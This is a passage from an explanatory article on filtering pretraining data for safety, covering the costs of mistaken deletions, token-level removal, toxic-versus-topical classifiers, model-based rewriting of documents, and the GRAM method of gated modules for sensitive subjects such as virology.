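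The experiment doesn't settle whether developers should filter for safety, because its filters targeted foreign languages, repetition and poor writing. The researchers measured loss and standard benchmarks but didn't test for toxicity or dangerous knowledge. Lower loss can also be undesirable, since a model that predicts virology papers better has probably learned more virology, which a biosecurity filter is meant to prevent. A large model may be able to train on abusive text without getting worse at other things, but it can still reproduce that text when prompted.

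The results suggest that mistaken deletions will become more harmful. EleutherAI could replace the documents it deleted, but a developer that has already used all the text it can find has no replacements. Precision will therefore matter more for future filters, including those that target a real danger.

### Ways to lose less

Rathi and Radford expect the advantage of token removal over document removal to matter most when data is scarce. But token removal still depends on a classifier. If the classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse, the model will train on sentences in that dialect with words missing.

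To avoid removing harmless text, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trained a classifier to separate toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without being harmful. On a test set, 88% of the pages it marked as toxic were labeled toxic, and it found 81% of all the toxic pages. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported on harm, such as news. The test set contained a smaller share of safe pages than the web does, so in practice false alarms would make up a larger share of the pages the classifier removed.

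A developer can also rewrite a document instead of deleting it. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to remove unacceptable content while changing as little else as possible. In their fullest test, on personal information, the model removed 99% of it, compared with 53% for a commercial detector, and was less likely to alter harmless numbers that looked like personal information. They report that the method also made very toxic conversations much less toxic, and that models trained on the rewritten conversations still learned useful facts from them.

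In the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training on it, because running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token and training takes about six. A smaller model would take less computation, but the smaller ones that Jiang and colleagues tried changed more harmless text unless the researchers adapted them to the task. Rewriting could also remove dialect that a developer wants to keep, if the model turns a post in African American English into standard English while removing an insult.

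For hazardous knowledge, which rewriting may preserve, Roland and colleagues propose a way to give trusted users what a filter would have removed. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a network. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology modules always learn from the text, while the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time. The output of a layer is

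h_out = sum of mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main part, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. Setting the virology module's m to 0 switches it off, and a vetted laboratory could get the same model with it switched on.

A test on children's stories treated four topics as sensitive. On topics that were switched on, GRAM matched the loss of an ordinary model given 95% as much training, compared with 96% for separate filtered models. One GRAM model replaced five filtered ones and took a fifth as much training as all five together. On the realistic subjects, a model with a module switched off also resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model, though the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on. A company would have to delete the sensitive modules before releasing the model's parameters, since anyone could otherwise switch those modules back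 on.

GRAM doesn't help with harmless text that a toxicity filter deletes by mistake, such as text written in some dialects. People shouldn't need special permission to use a model that understands their dialect, so a developer would have to leave that text in the training data for everyone.
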